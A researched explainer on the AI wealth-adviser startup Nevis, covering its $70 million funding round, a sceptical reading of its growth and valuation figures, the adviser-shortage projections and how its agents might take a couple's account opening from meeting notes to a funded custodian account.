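# Nevis's $70 million funding round and its AI platform for wealth advisers

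## What is Nevis, and what work is it meant to take over?

Nevis is a New York company that makes AI software for US financial advisory firms. On 26 October 2026 it announced that it had raised $70 million from investors including the venture fund EQT Ventures, which led the round, and the broker Charles Schwab. It plans to spend the money on adding features to its AI agents, connecting to more outside systems and hiring, Stanciuc reported in *Nevis raises $70M to expand its AI platform for wealth advisers* (2026).

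Mark Swan, Philipp Burda and Ivan Chalov, three former executives of the digital bank Revolut, founded Nevis in late 2024. Swan is now its chief executive. The idea came from a project at Revolut in which he used early OpenAI models to automate back-office work, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Former Revolut execs raise $70 million*. Swan thought that older financial firms might struggle to build such tools themselves. Wealth management stood out because advisers spent, by his account, up to 80% of their day on administration.

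In Bloomberg's *Sequoia Bets on AI Startup to Ease Wealth Advisers’ Grunt Work* (2025), Swan said the work Nevis is meant to automate ranges from meeting minutes to account openings, and was adamant that AI would not replace the adviser. Focus Financial Partners, a very large advisory group that signed up in October 2026, will start with account opening, client onboarding and similar repetitive jobs, its chief operating officer Justin Ferri said in Cohen's *Focus adds Nevis as advisor AI tools face potential overlap* (2026). In a post that Cohen quotes, Swan gives a longer list that includes preparing for meetings, writing emails, finding new business and building financial plans. Building financial plans is more than paperwork, since a plan is a good part of what the client pays for.

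### How an advisory firm works

A financial adviser helps people decide how much to save, what to invest in and when they can afford to retire, and usually manages their investments as well. Nevis sells mainly to registered investment advisers (RIAs), which are firms registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state to give investment advice. The law requires them to act in their clients' interest.

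Most of these firms are small. The Investment Adviser Association's *2026 Investment Adviser Industry Snapshot Shows Continued Growth in Demand* (2026) counted 16,544 advisory firms in 2025, and those that mainly serve individuals averaged 8 employees and $424 million of client assets. Focus is far larger, with 6,300 people in 330 locations and more than $570 billion in assets.

The firm does not normally keep its clients' money itself. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that an adviser with power over clients' funds must, with limited exceptions, place them with a "qualified custodian", typically a bank or a broker. Schwab and Fidelity are two large custodians. The custodian holds the cash and securities, carries out the adviser's instructions and sends the client a statement at least every quarter, which the client can check against the adviser's reports. This is a sensible protection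 against theft, but it means that a new client usually faces two sets of paperwork, one to hire the adviser and one to open an account with the custodian.

Most advisory firms charge a percentage of the assets they look after. At 1% a year, a client with $1 million pays $10,000, whether opening the account took three hours of form-filling or thirty. If markets lift the account to $1.1 million, the fee rises to $11,000, even if the firm does no more work.

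The 1% figure is realistic, as NerdWallet's *What Will a Financial Advisor Cost You?* gives an average of 0.96%. In 2024, 95.5% of SEC-registered firms offered asset-based fees, though only 17.4% relied on them alone, according to InvestmentNews' *Asset-based fees remain dominant, fixed and hourly models gaining ground among RIAs* (2025). Many also charge fixed or hourly fees, often for a single piece of work such as a financial plan.

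Under this arrangement, administration costs money but brings in no revenue by itself. At a flat 1% fee, an average firm with $424 million in client assets would take in about $4.2 million a year. If every client had $1 million, its eight employees would have 424 accounts, or 53 each. Some of those eight are support staff, who prepare forms, arrange transfers, chase signatures and book meetings. Advisers do whatever the support staff can't get to. To increase revenue without waiting for markets to rise, a firm needs more clients or richer ones, and each new client starts with paperwork.

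### The same details, typed several times

Much of that paperwork is copying. In *Partnering with Nevis*, the investment firm ICONIQ, which backs Nevis, lists the kinds of software that Nevis connects: customer relationship management (CRM), portfolio reporting, planning, custodial, communication and file storage tools. Suppose a married couple bring their $1 million to a firm that has one of each.

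| Program | What the firm does with it | What someone has to enter or file for the couple |
|---|---|---|
| CRM | Keeps client records, notes and tasks | Names, birth dates, address, phone numbers, family details |
| Financial planning software | Estimates whether savings will last | Names, birth dates, incomes, savings, state of residence |
| Custodian's portal | Opens accounts and sends instructions | Names, birth dates, address, Social Security numbers, beneficiaries |
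| Portfolio reporting software | Tracks holdings and returns | Names, account numbers, which accounts belong together |
| Email | Handles questions, forms and reminders | Email addresses, attachments, often the same details again |
| Document storage | Keeps signed agreements and identity documents | Scans, labelled with the couple's names |

The couple's names go into every row and their birth dates into at least three. When they move, someone has to change the address in the CRM and at the custodian, and probably in the planning software too, because state taxes differ. A mistake in any of these entries can cause a form to be returned. Integrations, which let one program read or write data in another, save firms some of the retyping, but seldom all of it.

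InvestmentNews' *Nevis Raises $70M. Is the Market for an AI Hub Big Enough?* (2026) describes what people in the trade call the "swivel chair" problem. Each program has its own login and screen, and the adviser switches between them all day, losing some of the time the software was supposed to save.

Swan told Grigera Naón that advisers use eight to ten separate systems. Carolina Brochado, the head of EQT Ventures, said in the same article that an average adviser deals with "about seven outdated systems". Swan is selling Nevis and Brochado has just invested in it, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The general complaint is much easier to believe, because customers make it too. Ferri told Cohen that much of the early work at Focus consists of connecting Nevis to the firm's custodians, CRM, portfolio management and planning platforms, so that staff record information once and it reaches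 everywhere it is needed.

### Notetakers and agents

The underlying technology is the language model, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what text should come next. This ability lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write letters. Claude and ChatGPT both run on language models. On its own, a language model only produces text, so it can write instructions for opening a brokerage account but can't open one.

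The first AI products that many advisory firms bought stayed close to that limit. An AI notetaker transcribes a client meeting, then drafts a summary, a follow-up email and a list of tasks. If the couple said they want a joint account, the list will include a task such as "open joint account", but a person then has to open it.

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps in other programs to finish a task. The software gives the model a goal, such as opening a joint account, and a list of permitted actions, such as searching the CRM, reading a stored document, filling in a field on a form or asking a member of staff. The model picks an action, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next one. If the CRM has no birth date for one of the spouses, the model might look for it in a scanned passport, or stop and ask.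 Nobody had to foresee that gap and write a rule for it, which is the main advantage of agents over older kinds of automation but also makes them harder to predict.

Commercial products usually mix the two approaches. According to *AI operating system race heats up as Nevis raises $70 million* (Almazora, 2026), Nevis's competitor Zeplyn uses agents to interpret information and choose next steps within set limits, and fixed rules to validate the data and update the systems. The workflow also pauses at points the firm has chosen so that a person can approve the next step.

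Companies use the word "agent" more loosely than this. *Nevis accelerates advisor productivity with Claude*, published by Anthropic, which makes a model Nevis uses, describes "AI Meeting Agents" that create transcripts, correct speech-recognition errors and write meeting summaries. By the definitions above, these are notetakers. The label is a worse guide than whether the software changes anything in another program without a person retyping it.

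Nevis seems to have moved from a meeting tool towards a platform for running an adviser's other software, though accounts of when differ. In December 2025, Nevis said its platform already handled work from meeting preparation to opening custodian accounts. The InvestmentNews article on the latest round describes the product at that time as more of a notetaking and meeting support tool. It describes today's version as an interface that sits on top of a firm's other programs, draws data from them and runs workflows, with "a sprinkling of AI agents". Nevis and several rivals call this kind of product an "AI operating system", which is a marketing term for one program from which an adviser can run all the others and is unrelated to operating systems like Windows.

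### The adviser shortage

Nevis also claims that a lack of adviser time keeps millions of families from getting good advice. The best-known figures behind this concern come from McKinsey's 2025 report *The looming advisor shortage in US wealth management*. McKinsey estimates that 110,000 advisers, 38% of the total, will retire within a decade, and that the industry will be short roughly 100,000 advisers by 2034 (range 90,000 to 110,000). These figures cover the whole industry, including advisers at big brokerages, so they extend beyond Nevis's market.

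Retirements are not the main cause of the shortage. McKinsey projects that recruits will replace nearly all of the advisers who leave, so the total falls by only about 0.2% a year. From around 290,000 advisers, that is a loss of about 6,000 over ten years.

Nearly all of the gap comes from expected demand. McKinsey thinks the number of client relationships could grow from 53 million in 2024 to between 67 and 71 million in 2034. Advisers now average about 183 relationships each. At that ratio, the industry will need 366,000 to 388,000 advisers in 2034 but will have about 284,000. The gap is then roughly 82,000 to 104,000, close to McKinsey's own figure.

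So the projection depends heavily on the ratio staying constant, which is what McKinsey means by "at current advisor productivity levels". But by McKinsey's own figures, relationships grew by 1.8% a year over the past decade and the number of advisers by 0.3%, so the average adviser's load rose by about 1.5% a year. Another ten years of that would shrink the gap to between 30,000 and 50,000. McKinsey argues that firms have already made most of the easy improvements, such as digital account opening and client self-service. That may well be right, but the 100,000 figure is still based on productivity not improving at all.

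Demand is uncertain too. McKinsey's range implies demand growth of 2.4% to 3% a year, faster than in the past decade. The Investment Adviser Association reports that the number of clients rose by 7.7% in 2025, to 73.7 million. But InvestmentNews' *RIAs grew assets sharply in 2025* reports essentially no client growth at firms with under $100 million in assets, while the median firm with more than $10 billion grew its client numbers by 4.11%. If there is a shortage of advisers, it will probably affect large firms first.

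People discussing demand for advice also point to inheritance. The research firm Cerulli (2024) projects that $124 trillion will change hands through 2048, with $105 trillion going to heirs and $18 trillion to charity. Nearly $100 trillion of the total will come from baby boomers and older generations. The projection doesn't measure how many recipients will want an adviser, but the transfers could still add to advisers' workload. If a client with $3 million dies and three children inherit equally, a firm that keeps all three has three relationships to look after instead of one and three sets of accounts to open, while its fees at 1% remain $30,000 a year.

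To reduce the shortage, McKinsey wants the industry to add a net 30,000 to 80,000 advisers over ten years, compared with 8,000 in the previous ten, and to raise productivity by 10% to 20%, which it equates to another 30,000 to 60,000 advisers. AI is the largest single item in the productivity estimate. McKinsey thinks it could save 6% to 12% of advisers' time if average adoption reaches 30% to 40%. Working in teams could free 3% to 6% of capacity, centralised marketing 3% to 4%, and better conventional software, with less switching between screens and less manual data entry, 1% to 3%. On a base of 290,000 advisers, the AI saving is equivalent to 17,000 to 35,000 people, or between a sixth and a third of the projected gap. McKinsey made that estimate in 2025, and AI agents have improved a great deal since, so it may be too low. Even if the saving were twice as large, firms would still have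 to recruit some advisers at the lower end of the range.

The gap would also shrink if fewer people wanted a human adviser. McKinsey found that almost 80% of affluent households would rather pay 0.5% or more of their assets for human advice than about 0.1% for a customised digital service. But its survey data ends in 2023, when the digital alternative was much worse than it is now. Swan's bet depends on AI being good enough to do an adviser's paperwork and on clients continuing to pay for a human adviser.

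## What were the terms of the round, and what do the growth figures show?

The Series B was Nevis's third funding round in about two years. It followed a $5 million seed round and a $35 million Series A, bringing the total to $110 million, according to InvestmentNews. These amounts are well documented, but there is much less evidence for the valuation, and Nevis is the only source for the growth figures that might justify it. Some of those figures look less impressive when compared with what Nevis's customers publish about their own size.

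### From Revolut to the Series A

The founders met at Revolut's London office. The fullest account is Boidock's *Bringing AI to Wealth Management*, a friendly profile that Sequoia Capital, Nevis's first investor, published on its site. Swan joined Revolut in the summer of 2021 and found on his first day that his manager had left, so he reported to Chalov instead. Swan later led global strategy and operations. Chalov started as a data scientist and rose to run the consumer business. Burda led the financial crime team, then data science for retail products, and finally Revolut's generative AI products.

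Swan left Revolut in the spring of 2024 without a company to go to. Sequoia already had him on a list of possible founders, and one of its partners, George Robson, had worked at Revolut until 2020. The firm invested the $5 million in September 2024. According to Boidock, Burda and Chalov then left Revolut to join Swan, but Grigera Naón says all three left together.

Nevis first planned to sell in the UK. Robson and his colleague Luciana Lixandru pushed the founders to consider larger markets where companies were adopting AI faster, and they chose the US, where advisers had the same complaints and seemed readier to buy. Swan did much of the early selling in person. He flew to California to meet the president of United Capital and drove four hours across Florida for a half-hour appointment with an executive of Apollon Wealth Management, and both firms signed. Nevis still sells to a small number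 of large firms, so a single contract can change its totals substantially.

Nevis came out of stealth in December 2025, when it announced its Series A from Sequoia, ICONIQ and Ribbit Capital. Lixandru joined the board. ICONIQ manages money for very rich families and invests in start-ups, so it knows the work Nevis's customers do. Ribbit was an early backer of Revolut. The readable part of Bloomberg's story on the round gives no valuation, but *Nevis Wealth*, a company profile on the job site Simplify, reposts a Tech Funding News article that attributes a $200 million valuation to Bloomberg.

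The investors may have agreed that price well before December. Nevis said the Series A came less than a year after the seed round. If the seed round took place in September 2024, the Series A must have taken place by about September 2025. The Series B would then have come more than a year after the Series A, although the two announcements were less than eleven months apart.

### The Series B

EQT Ventures, the venture arm of the Swedish investment group EQT, led the round. Its head, Carolina Brochado, joins the board. The other new investors are Charles Schwab, which is the custodian for many of the firms Nevis sells to, and QuantumLight, a fund set up by Revolut's founder, Nik Storonsky. Sequoia, ICONIQ and Ribbit put in more money. Press reports don't break down the $70 million by investor.

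Several of these investors had ties to the founders before Nevis existed. Storonsky was their boss, and Ribbit and Robson both knew Revolut from the inside. People who have watched a team work know more about it than a stranger does, but they may also be more inclined to back it. Existing shareholders also have a mild interest in a high price, which raises the paper value of their stakes, while a new investor wants a low one. EQT's presence is therefore better evidence on the price than the return of the earlier backers, since the lead investor normally negotiates the terms.

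Stanciuc says Nevis plans to build new features and integrations and to hire for its product and sales teams. It has about 70 employees and has opened a second office in London. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including computing and office space, the current team costs $21 million a year, which the new money alone would cover for more than three years. Nevis presumably raised this much because it intends to grow well beyond its current size.

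The reported valuation is $500 million. Grigera Naón attributes it to one person familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity, and other outlets repeat Grigera Naón's report. The figure is plausible but has no second source, and Grigera Naón does not specify whether it includes the new $70 million.

The share of the company that investors bought depends on whether the $500 million valuation is pre-money or post-money. A pre-money valuation is what the investors and founders agree the company is worth before the new cash arrives. Adding the cash gives the post-money valuation, and the investors' stake is their money divided by that total. If $500 million is the post-money valuation, they bought 70/500, or 14%. If it is the pre-money valuation, the post-money valuation is $570 million and they bought 70/570, or about 12.3%.

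It is also unclear whether the $200 million Series A valuation was pre-money or post-money. The Series A investors' $35 million bought 17.5% of the company if it was post-money, or 14.9% if it was pre-money. The gain for someone who already held shares equals the pre-money value of the new round divided by the post-money value of the Series A, so it depends on both unknowns and may differ from the 2.5-fold gain suggested by the headline figures of $200 million and $500 million.

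| | $500M includes the new $70M | $500M excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | $430M | $500M |
| Value after the new money | $500M | $570M |
| Stake sold in the Series B | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| Rise in share price, if the earlier $200M included the Series A money | 2.15-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Rise in share price, if it excluded that money | 1.8-fold | 2.1-fold |

So an earlier shareholder's gain was between 1.8-fold and 2.5-fold, or a little lower if Nevis also issued new shares to its staff. That gain is on paper. A start-up's valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, but the newest shares usually carry rights that the founders' and employees' shares lack, such as the right to be repaid first if the company is sold at a low price. Nevis has not published the terms of its newest shares.

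### Assets on the platform

Nevis says assets on its platform rose from $50 billion to $700 billion in 2026, a 14-fold increase, and are growing by about $75 billion a month. The figure is the total client assets of the advisory firms that use the software. Nevis doesn't own or invest this money.

Press coverage could easily give readers the impression that the $700 billion is managed on Nevis's platform. Stanciuc describes "client assets managed through its platform", and Almazora and Cohen both write of assets "on its platform". The Tech Funding News article goes furthest, calling the figure "the share of assets actually managed on its platform". Grigera Naón is more careful and refers to assets managed by advisory firms that use Nevis. The company described the measure similarly when it introduced it in December 2025, writing that it supported advisers that "collectively manage more than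 $50 billion in client assets".

Under that definition, the total depends on how big the customers are and hardly at all on how much they use the software. United Capital had $24 billion in assets and more than 14,000 clients when it appeared in the December announcement. All $24 billion would count whether every adviser there used Nevis daily or only one team had tried it. The total also rises when a customer buys another firm, as when IEQ Capital added $5.3 billion by acquiring EPIQ Capital Group in 2025. Market gains raise it too. A 10% gain in clients' portfolios would add $70 billion to a $700 billion total, nearly a month's reported growth, without a new sale by Nevis.

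Nevis has roughly 20 customers, according to Grigera Naón. Spread evenly, $700 billion would give each of them $35 billion, more than 80 times the $424 million that an average US advisory firm for individuals looks after. Growing by $75 billion a month would require signing about 177 firms of that average size, so the growth clearly comes from a few very large firms.

The $700 billion figure is still decent evidence that Nevis can sell to large firms. Big advisory firms have compliance departments and a lot to lose from a data leak, so they don't casually give client records to a two-year-old company. AlTi Global's *AlTi Tiedemann Global Partners with Leading AI Wealth Platform Nevis* announced the software's deployment across the firm, which has $90 billion in assets, and mentions an "extensive market evaluation" beforehand. A press release can be expected to say that, but AlTi did choose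 Nevis over its rivals, and so did other firms with the staff to make a comparison.

### How much of the $700 billion is Focus?

One customer, Focus Financial Partners, could account for most of Nevis's $700 billion total. Focus's $570 billion in client assets equals 81% of that figure. Focus announced on 15 October 2026 that Nevis would be the AI platform for its main advisory business, Focus Partners Wealth, and for its other units. Cohen's article on the contract gave the $700 billion figure four days later, before the funding announcement, but there is no published total from before Focus signed.

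Neither company has said publicly whether the $700 billion includes Focus, but the sizes of the other customers narrow the possibilities. AlTi has $90 billion and United Capital $24 billion. The best available figure for IEQ Capital is $42 billion, from BriefGlance's *IEQ Capital Founders Dominate Forbes List, Capping Meteoric Rise* (2026), which is a weak source, but the figure isn't crucial. Together the three have $156 billion. The table adds different amounts for Focus to that total and shows what remains of the $700 billion for the 16 or so other customers.

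| How much of Focus Nevis counts | Focus, AlTi, IEQ and United Capital together | Left for about 16 other customers | Average for each of the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $570B | $726B | Nothing (the total is already $26B too high) | – |
| A rounder $500B | $656B | $44B | $2.8B |
| Only Focus Partners Wealth, $182B | $338B | $362B | $23B |
| None | $156B | $544B | $34B |

The last row is hard to believe because it requires 16 other customers that are on average bigger than United Capital, which Nevis has featured prominently in its publicity since 2025. A company with that many larger clients would probably have named a few more of them. The third row, which uses the $181.86 billion that Focus Financial Partners (2026) reported for Focus Partners Wealth at the start of the year, has the same problem to a lesser degree.

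Counting all of Focus gives too high a total, by more than $26 billion once Apollon and the other customers are included, but differences in dates and definitions could explain much of the excess. AlTi's $90 billion covers assets it either manages or advises on, while the figure for Focus Partners Wealth follows a regulatory definition. The $500 billion row fits best because it leaves the remaining customers with believable sizes. Another news story on Simplify's page also describes Focus as having "more than $500B in client assets", so Nevis may have used the same round number. One of the reposted articles attributes much of the platform's scale to Focus, without giving a source. None of this is proof, but the most likely explanation is that Nevis counts most or all of Focus.

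If so, the growth figures need to be read differently. If Focus accounts for $500 billion, the platform's other assets rose fourfold in about nine and a half months, from $50 billion to $200 billion, or by roughly $16 billion a month. If Nevis counts the full $570 billion, the other customers have at most $130 billion, and growth without Focus was about $8 billion a month.

The claimed $75 billion a month is then mostly an average. Dividing the $650 billion increase by the nine and a half months to mid-October gives about $68 billion a month, close to Nevis's number, but one contract signed in October would account for over three-quarters of the increase. Stanciuc writes that Nevis "now adds" about $75 billion a month, and Almazora writes that assets are "currently growing" at that rate. Both phrases suggest a steady flow that could continue into 2027. To sustain that rate, Nevis would have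 to sign nearly one more firm of AlTi's size every month.

It would also mean that most of the $700 billion belongs to a customer that has barely started using Nevis. In October, Focus was still connecting Nevis to its other systems. Swan promises that every Focus adviser will work from Nevis, but Ferri did not tell Cohen how many will have access. Software companies commonly count customers at signing, but this makes the total a poor guide to how much advisers use the software today.

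### Revenue

Revenue is a better measure, because a firm that pays for software at least intends to use it. Nevis reports that its revenue grew more than 25-fold in 2026. It hasn't disclosed the starting figure, which could have been very small because the company had only just come out of stealth.

It is also unclear which revenue figures Nevis is comparing. Young software companies often quote annualised revenue, meaning the latest month multiplied by twelve, and some include contracts that customers have signed but not begun to pay for. If Nevis includes such contracts, the Focus contract could account for much of this increase too.

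The growth figure and the valuations together imply that the price per dollar of Nevis's revenue has fallen tenfold, whatever its starting revenue. If revenue was $*R* million when Nevis was worth $200 million, each dollar of revenue was valued at 200/*R* dollars. With revenue of $25*R* million and a valuation of $500 million, that figure is 500/(25*R*), or 20/*R*.

Uncertainty over pre-money and post-money values widens that to a fall of about nine to twelve times. If the Series A investors set their price in the summer of 2025, when revenue was presumably lower than at year-end, the fall was steeper.

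The level is another matter. These three starting points are invented, but all of them are consistent with what Nevis has published:

| Annual revenue at the start of 2026 | After 25-fold growth | Average per customer, with 20 customers | Price per $1 of revenue at the $200M valuation | Price per $1 of revenue at the $500M valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $5M | $250,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
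| $1M | $25M | $1.25M | $200 | $20 |
| $2M | $50M | $2.5M | $100 | $10 |

If the top row is right, the new investors paid a very high price for a small business and need several more years of very fast growth, while the bottom row would mean they got a bargain. An average of $2.5 million per customer looks high for a firm the size of United Capital, though Focus alone could raise the average a lot. The top two rows seem more likely, but they still differ by a factor of five.

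Investors hope to see the price per dollar of revenue fall after an early round. The Series A investors paid mainly for expected revenue, some of which has since arrived. The Series B was not necessarily cheap, though. Growth this fast also quickly becomes harder to sustain. Another 25-fold increase in a year would take Nevis's annual revenue from $25 million to $625 million, more than the company's reported valuation.

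Revenue also grew faster than assets on the platform (25-fold versus 14-fold), so Nevis earns at least 1.8 times as much per dollar of customers' assets as it did at the start of the year. This is mildly encouraging, because customers may have moved from cheap trials to full contracts or extended the software from one team to the whole firm. But the earliest customers may also have paid almost nothing, in which case any normal contract would have produced a very large multiple.

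### The 100,000 tasks

Nevis also reports that its agents have completed more than 100,000 "operational tasks". This is the only headline growth figure that directly concerns the software's work, and it would be the most useful one if Nevis defined a task. Stanciuc gives preparing plans and opening client accounts as examples of the agents' work. But Anthropic also calls Nevis's notetaking tools agents, so a meeting summary might count as a task too.

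The significance of the 100,000 figure depends on what counts as a task. An adviser who holds five client meetings a week produces about 250 meeting summaries a year, so 400 advisers would reach 100,000 within a year from summaries alone. AlTi alone has more than 450 professionals. If each task is an account that an agent opened from start to finish, 100,000 would be remarkable, equivalent to about seven new accounts for every United Capital client.

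The count of 100,000 tasks also has no start date. If all the tasks fell in the first ten months of 2026 and the 20 customers shared them equally, each firm averaged about 500 a month, or 24 per working day. At a firm with AlTi's headcount, that is one task per person roughly every four weeks. The tasks must really be spread very unevenly, since some customers joined only recently and others are much smaller, and usage may have risen sharply towards the end of the period. Still, 100,000 is a modest total for firms with $700 billion in assets, unless the tasks are large.

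"Completed" is also vague, since an agent might fill in an account application that an employee then corrects or the custodian returns for a missing signature. Nevis has not published how many tasks its agents started but failed to finish, or how often a person had to step in. A firm would need both numbers to decide whether it can safely take on more clients without hiring.

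## How does the software carry a task from a client meeting to an opened account?

Nevis and its backers describe the start of the process, the meeting notes and follow-up emails, in reasonable detail. They say much less about the end, when an agent has to get a custodian to accept an account application. Custodians and rival software companies have published enough about their own systems to supply some of the missing detail, but how Nevis's agents handle this stage is still partly guesswork.

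### The layers of the product

The software has roughly five layers. The bottom layer connects to the programs the firm already uses, and the next combines their data into a shared client record. Language models read that record and draft text from it. Agents use the models to carry out workflows in the firm's other programs, and the adviser reviews the results.

Public descriptions cover the first three layers fairly well. Boidock writes that Nevis draws on CRMs, email, messaging apps and stored documents to help advisers prepare for meetings, report on investment performance and make changes to clients' accounts. The Wealth Mosaic, a directory of wealth management software, lists meeting summaries, task lists, pre-meeting briefings, search across a firm's systems, client emails and account opening. Its whole description of account opening is "Automate data collection and submissions, saving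 hours opening new custodian accounts."

That leaves out most of what a cautious customer would want to know about the agents, such as where they pause, which actions need approval and what they do when two systems contain conflicting information. The clearest evidence of human review comes from a United Capital adviser quoted by Anthropic, who ends a meeting with a recap email "ready for me to review and send". Nevis probably requires at least as much supervision when an agent submits an account application, but this is an inference.

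Descriptions of the shared record also conflict. ICONIQ writes that Nevis's "unified data layer" becomes "the firm's system of record", which holds the authoritative copy of the data. Ben Henry-Moreland and Michael Kitces of the adviser website Kitces.com, who wrote the InvestmentNews article on the round, see only an interface over other tools. The difference matters if, for example, the CRM has a client's old address and the planning software has the new one. A system of record would hold the right address and send it to the other programs, and the firm could eventually stop paying for its CRM. With an interface, the CRM stays authoritative, and Nevis may show the old address until somebody corrects it in the CRM.

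Whether Nevis is described as an interface or a "system of record", the custodian remains the authority on what a client owns. The interface description better fits the rollout at Focus, which is connecting Nevis to its existing systems. "System of record" seems closer to what an investor would like Nevis to become. But Almazora lists CRM among the platform's own functions, so Nevis may be able to replace the CRM at some firms.

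### One couple's account

Suppose Siobhan and Peter Lowe, a married couple new to the firm, meet an adviser and decide to move $1 million from another broker into a joint account at Schwab. Siobhan asks to keep $50,000 in cash for a new roof. The first five steps in the table come from Anthropic's customer story about Nevis. The other four combine Schwab's published process with guesses about how an agent would take part.

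| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong | Who can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Sound of the meeting | Raw text | "$50,000" becomes "$15,000"; "Siobhan" becomes "Chevonne" | The adviser, by rereading it |
| Correction of speech errors | Raw text | Cleaned text | A believable error survives, or the model changes something that was right | The adviser |
| Summary | Cleaned text | Meeting notes | An idea the Lowes rejected appears as a decision | The adviser |
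| Tasks | Meeting notes | Tasks with subtasks, descriptions and assignees | A task is missing or too vague | The adviser or support staff |
| Draft email | Notes, earlier meetings, the adviser's writing style | Recap for the Lowes | A wrong figure or promise | The adviser before sending, the Lowes afterwards |
| Account application | Client record, identity documents, notes | Completed forms, ready for approval | Old address, wrong kind of joint ownership | Support staff, the adviser, the Lowes |
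| Signature | Completed forms | Approval from both spouses, the firm's countersignature | One spouse doesn't respond, or approves without reading | Support staff can chase a missing approval; careless reading is hard to detect |
| Custodian's checks | Approved forms | An open account, or a request for corrections | Details don't match the couple's documents | Schwab |
| Funding | Transfer request, details of the old account | $1 million in the new account | Names or account numbers don't match the old broker's records | Either broker, the adviser |

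Language models are good at correcting transcription errors that make no sense. If the raw transcript contains "wrath IRA", a model will almost certainly change it to "Roth IRA", a kind of retirement account. But if "$50,000 for a new roof" is transcribed as "$15,000 for a new roof", the phrase still makes sense, so nothing in it signals an error. The wrong figure then passes into the summary, the task list and the recap email. Siobhan is the person most likely to notice it, because she remembers what she asked for, so the email is a useful check if it includes the figure. If nobody catches the error, the adviser may invest $35,000 that the Lowes need for their roofer.

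The misspelled name is easier to fix if the software fills in the application from the scanned passport, which has "Siobhan", instead of the transcript, which has "Chevonne". An existing client's name would already be in the CRM, but the Lowes are new. Rules about which source to trust for each field may matter as much here as the quality of the model.

The hardest error to catch is a valid choice that is wrong for the client. "Open joint account" is an incomplete instruction, because US law recognises several kinds of joint ownership. Under joint ownership with right of survivorship, Peter would own the whole account if Siobhan died. If they were tenants in common, her share would go to her estate, and perhaps to children from an earlier marriage. Schwab's digital process supports further types, including community property with right of survivorship. The form could be complete and match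 all the Lowes' documents, and half the money could still go to the wrong person. Schwab can't tell when that is the case, so the agent needs to stop and ask the adviser, who may have to ask the Lowes.

Once the details are ready, the firm assembles a "digital envelope". According to Schwab's *What's New*, a page of product updates for advisers, the envelope can hold several accounts for one household, Schwab's forms and the firm's own agreements. The Lowes get one email and approve everything electronically. If the firm's documents need a countersignature, someone at the firm signs after both spouses approve. Schwab's system checks some information as the firm enters it, then processes the approved envelope. Schwab may also request bank documents for extra verification.

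In a pilot that Nevis's rival Advisor360° (2026) announced in August, advisers start a Schwab account from Advisor360°'s platform, trigger the client's envelope and automatically get the new account's details back. Zeplyn, another rival, connects to the same Schwab system to open accounts, according to Finovate's *Zeplyn Launches Agentic Account-Opening Workflow in Partnership with Schwab*. Nevis's own link may work similarly. An S&P Capital IQ item that Simplify reposts mentions plans for "deeper Schwab-specific integrations", which suggests that the current ones are limited. In November 2026, Schwab still listed direct connections as a future upgrade, which would let outside software submit account openings and money movements. Even once those connections exist, Schwab may limit what an agent can do through them.

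### Why opening an account took weeks

Almazora reports Nevis's estimate that advisers who use the platform can open accounts in days instead of weeks. Typing accounts for only part of the delay. *Alleviating financial advisers' pain with account openings*, an older InvestmentNews article, also blames the large number of account types and advisers' usual practice of working with several custodians. Around 2020, Fidelity reported that more than half of the advisers it surveyed were losing time with clients to account-opening paperwork.

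Much of the delay came from doing things twice or waiting to start the next step. Schwab's updates describe several examples while announcing the fixes:

- Until April 2025, correcting a new client's phone number or email address after sending the envelope meant cancelling it and starting again. If Peter had already approved, he had to approve a second time.
- Until September 2025, linking an outside bank account to several Schwab accounts took a separate envelope for each.
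- Until November 2025, a firm had to wait for new accounts to open before setting up standing transfers between them.
- Until May 2026, forms that Schwab hadn't fully digitised went to the client separately, on paper or through the e-signature service DocuSign.

More accurate applications could save more time than faster preparation, as an example with invented numbers suggests. Suppose the firm takes one day to prepare an application, the couple take three days to sign it, and the custodian takes two days to process it. The custodian returns 40% of applications for correction, and each of those goes through the whole process again. On average, an account then takes about 1.67 attempts, or 1/(1 − 0.4), and 10 days to open. If software cuts preparation to a few minutes but makes just as many mistakes, the average falls to 8.3 days. If preparation still takes a day but only 10% of applications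 come back, it falls to 6.7 days. Doing both lowers it to 5.6 days.

Most of the remaining time is spent waiting for people and institutions. Peter may be on holiday. US brokers have to verify a new customer's identity, and a mismatch can require another document. The old broker then has to release the assets, which usually takes several working days, and longer if some of them can't be transferred electronically. Software can send reminders and fill in the transfer request correctly, but it can't make the old broker release the assets faster. Nevis's claim is about opening accounts, and the assets may not arrive until some time after an account opens.

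Custodians have removed many of the old delays themselves. Schwab now advertises that a firm can open and fund several accounts for a household "in minutes". Since 2 November 2026, it has refused its own paper forms for new accounts that a firm could open digitally. Fidelity lets firms open up to ten accounts in one workflow, with up to three asset transfers for each. Firms can also collect many signatures through their own DocuSign accounts, although Schwab attaches conditions to some forms. A firm that moved from paper to these tools might cut the time to open an account from weeks to days without buying Nevis. A fair test would compare Nevis's customers with firms that already use these tools.

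### The models and tools

Anthropic's customer story is the most detailed public account of how Nevis built its software. At the time, Nevis used two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic doesn't say which tasks each model handled. Companies often use a small model for simple, frequent jobs and a large one for harder reasoning, and Nevis may have done the same.

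Nevis chose Claude partly because it could process a whole meeting transcript in a single request. Nevis had to cut transcripts into chunks for other models it tried, and this caused errors. If Siobhan asks for her brother to be a beneficiary in the fifth minute and changes her mind in the fiftieth, a model that receives only the first chunk will record the brother. A model that receives the whole transcript has both remarks, though it may still fail to connect them.

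For its meeting products, Nevis used Pydantic AI, an open-source Python toolkit for building agents. One of the toolkit's main uses is to force a model's output into a fixed structure, so that a birth date is always a date and a task always has an assignee. This catches malformed answers but not false ones, such as a birth date of 5 March instead of 3 May. For search and document analysis, Nevis connected directly to Anthropic's models.

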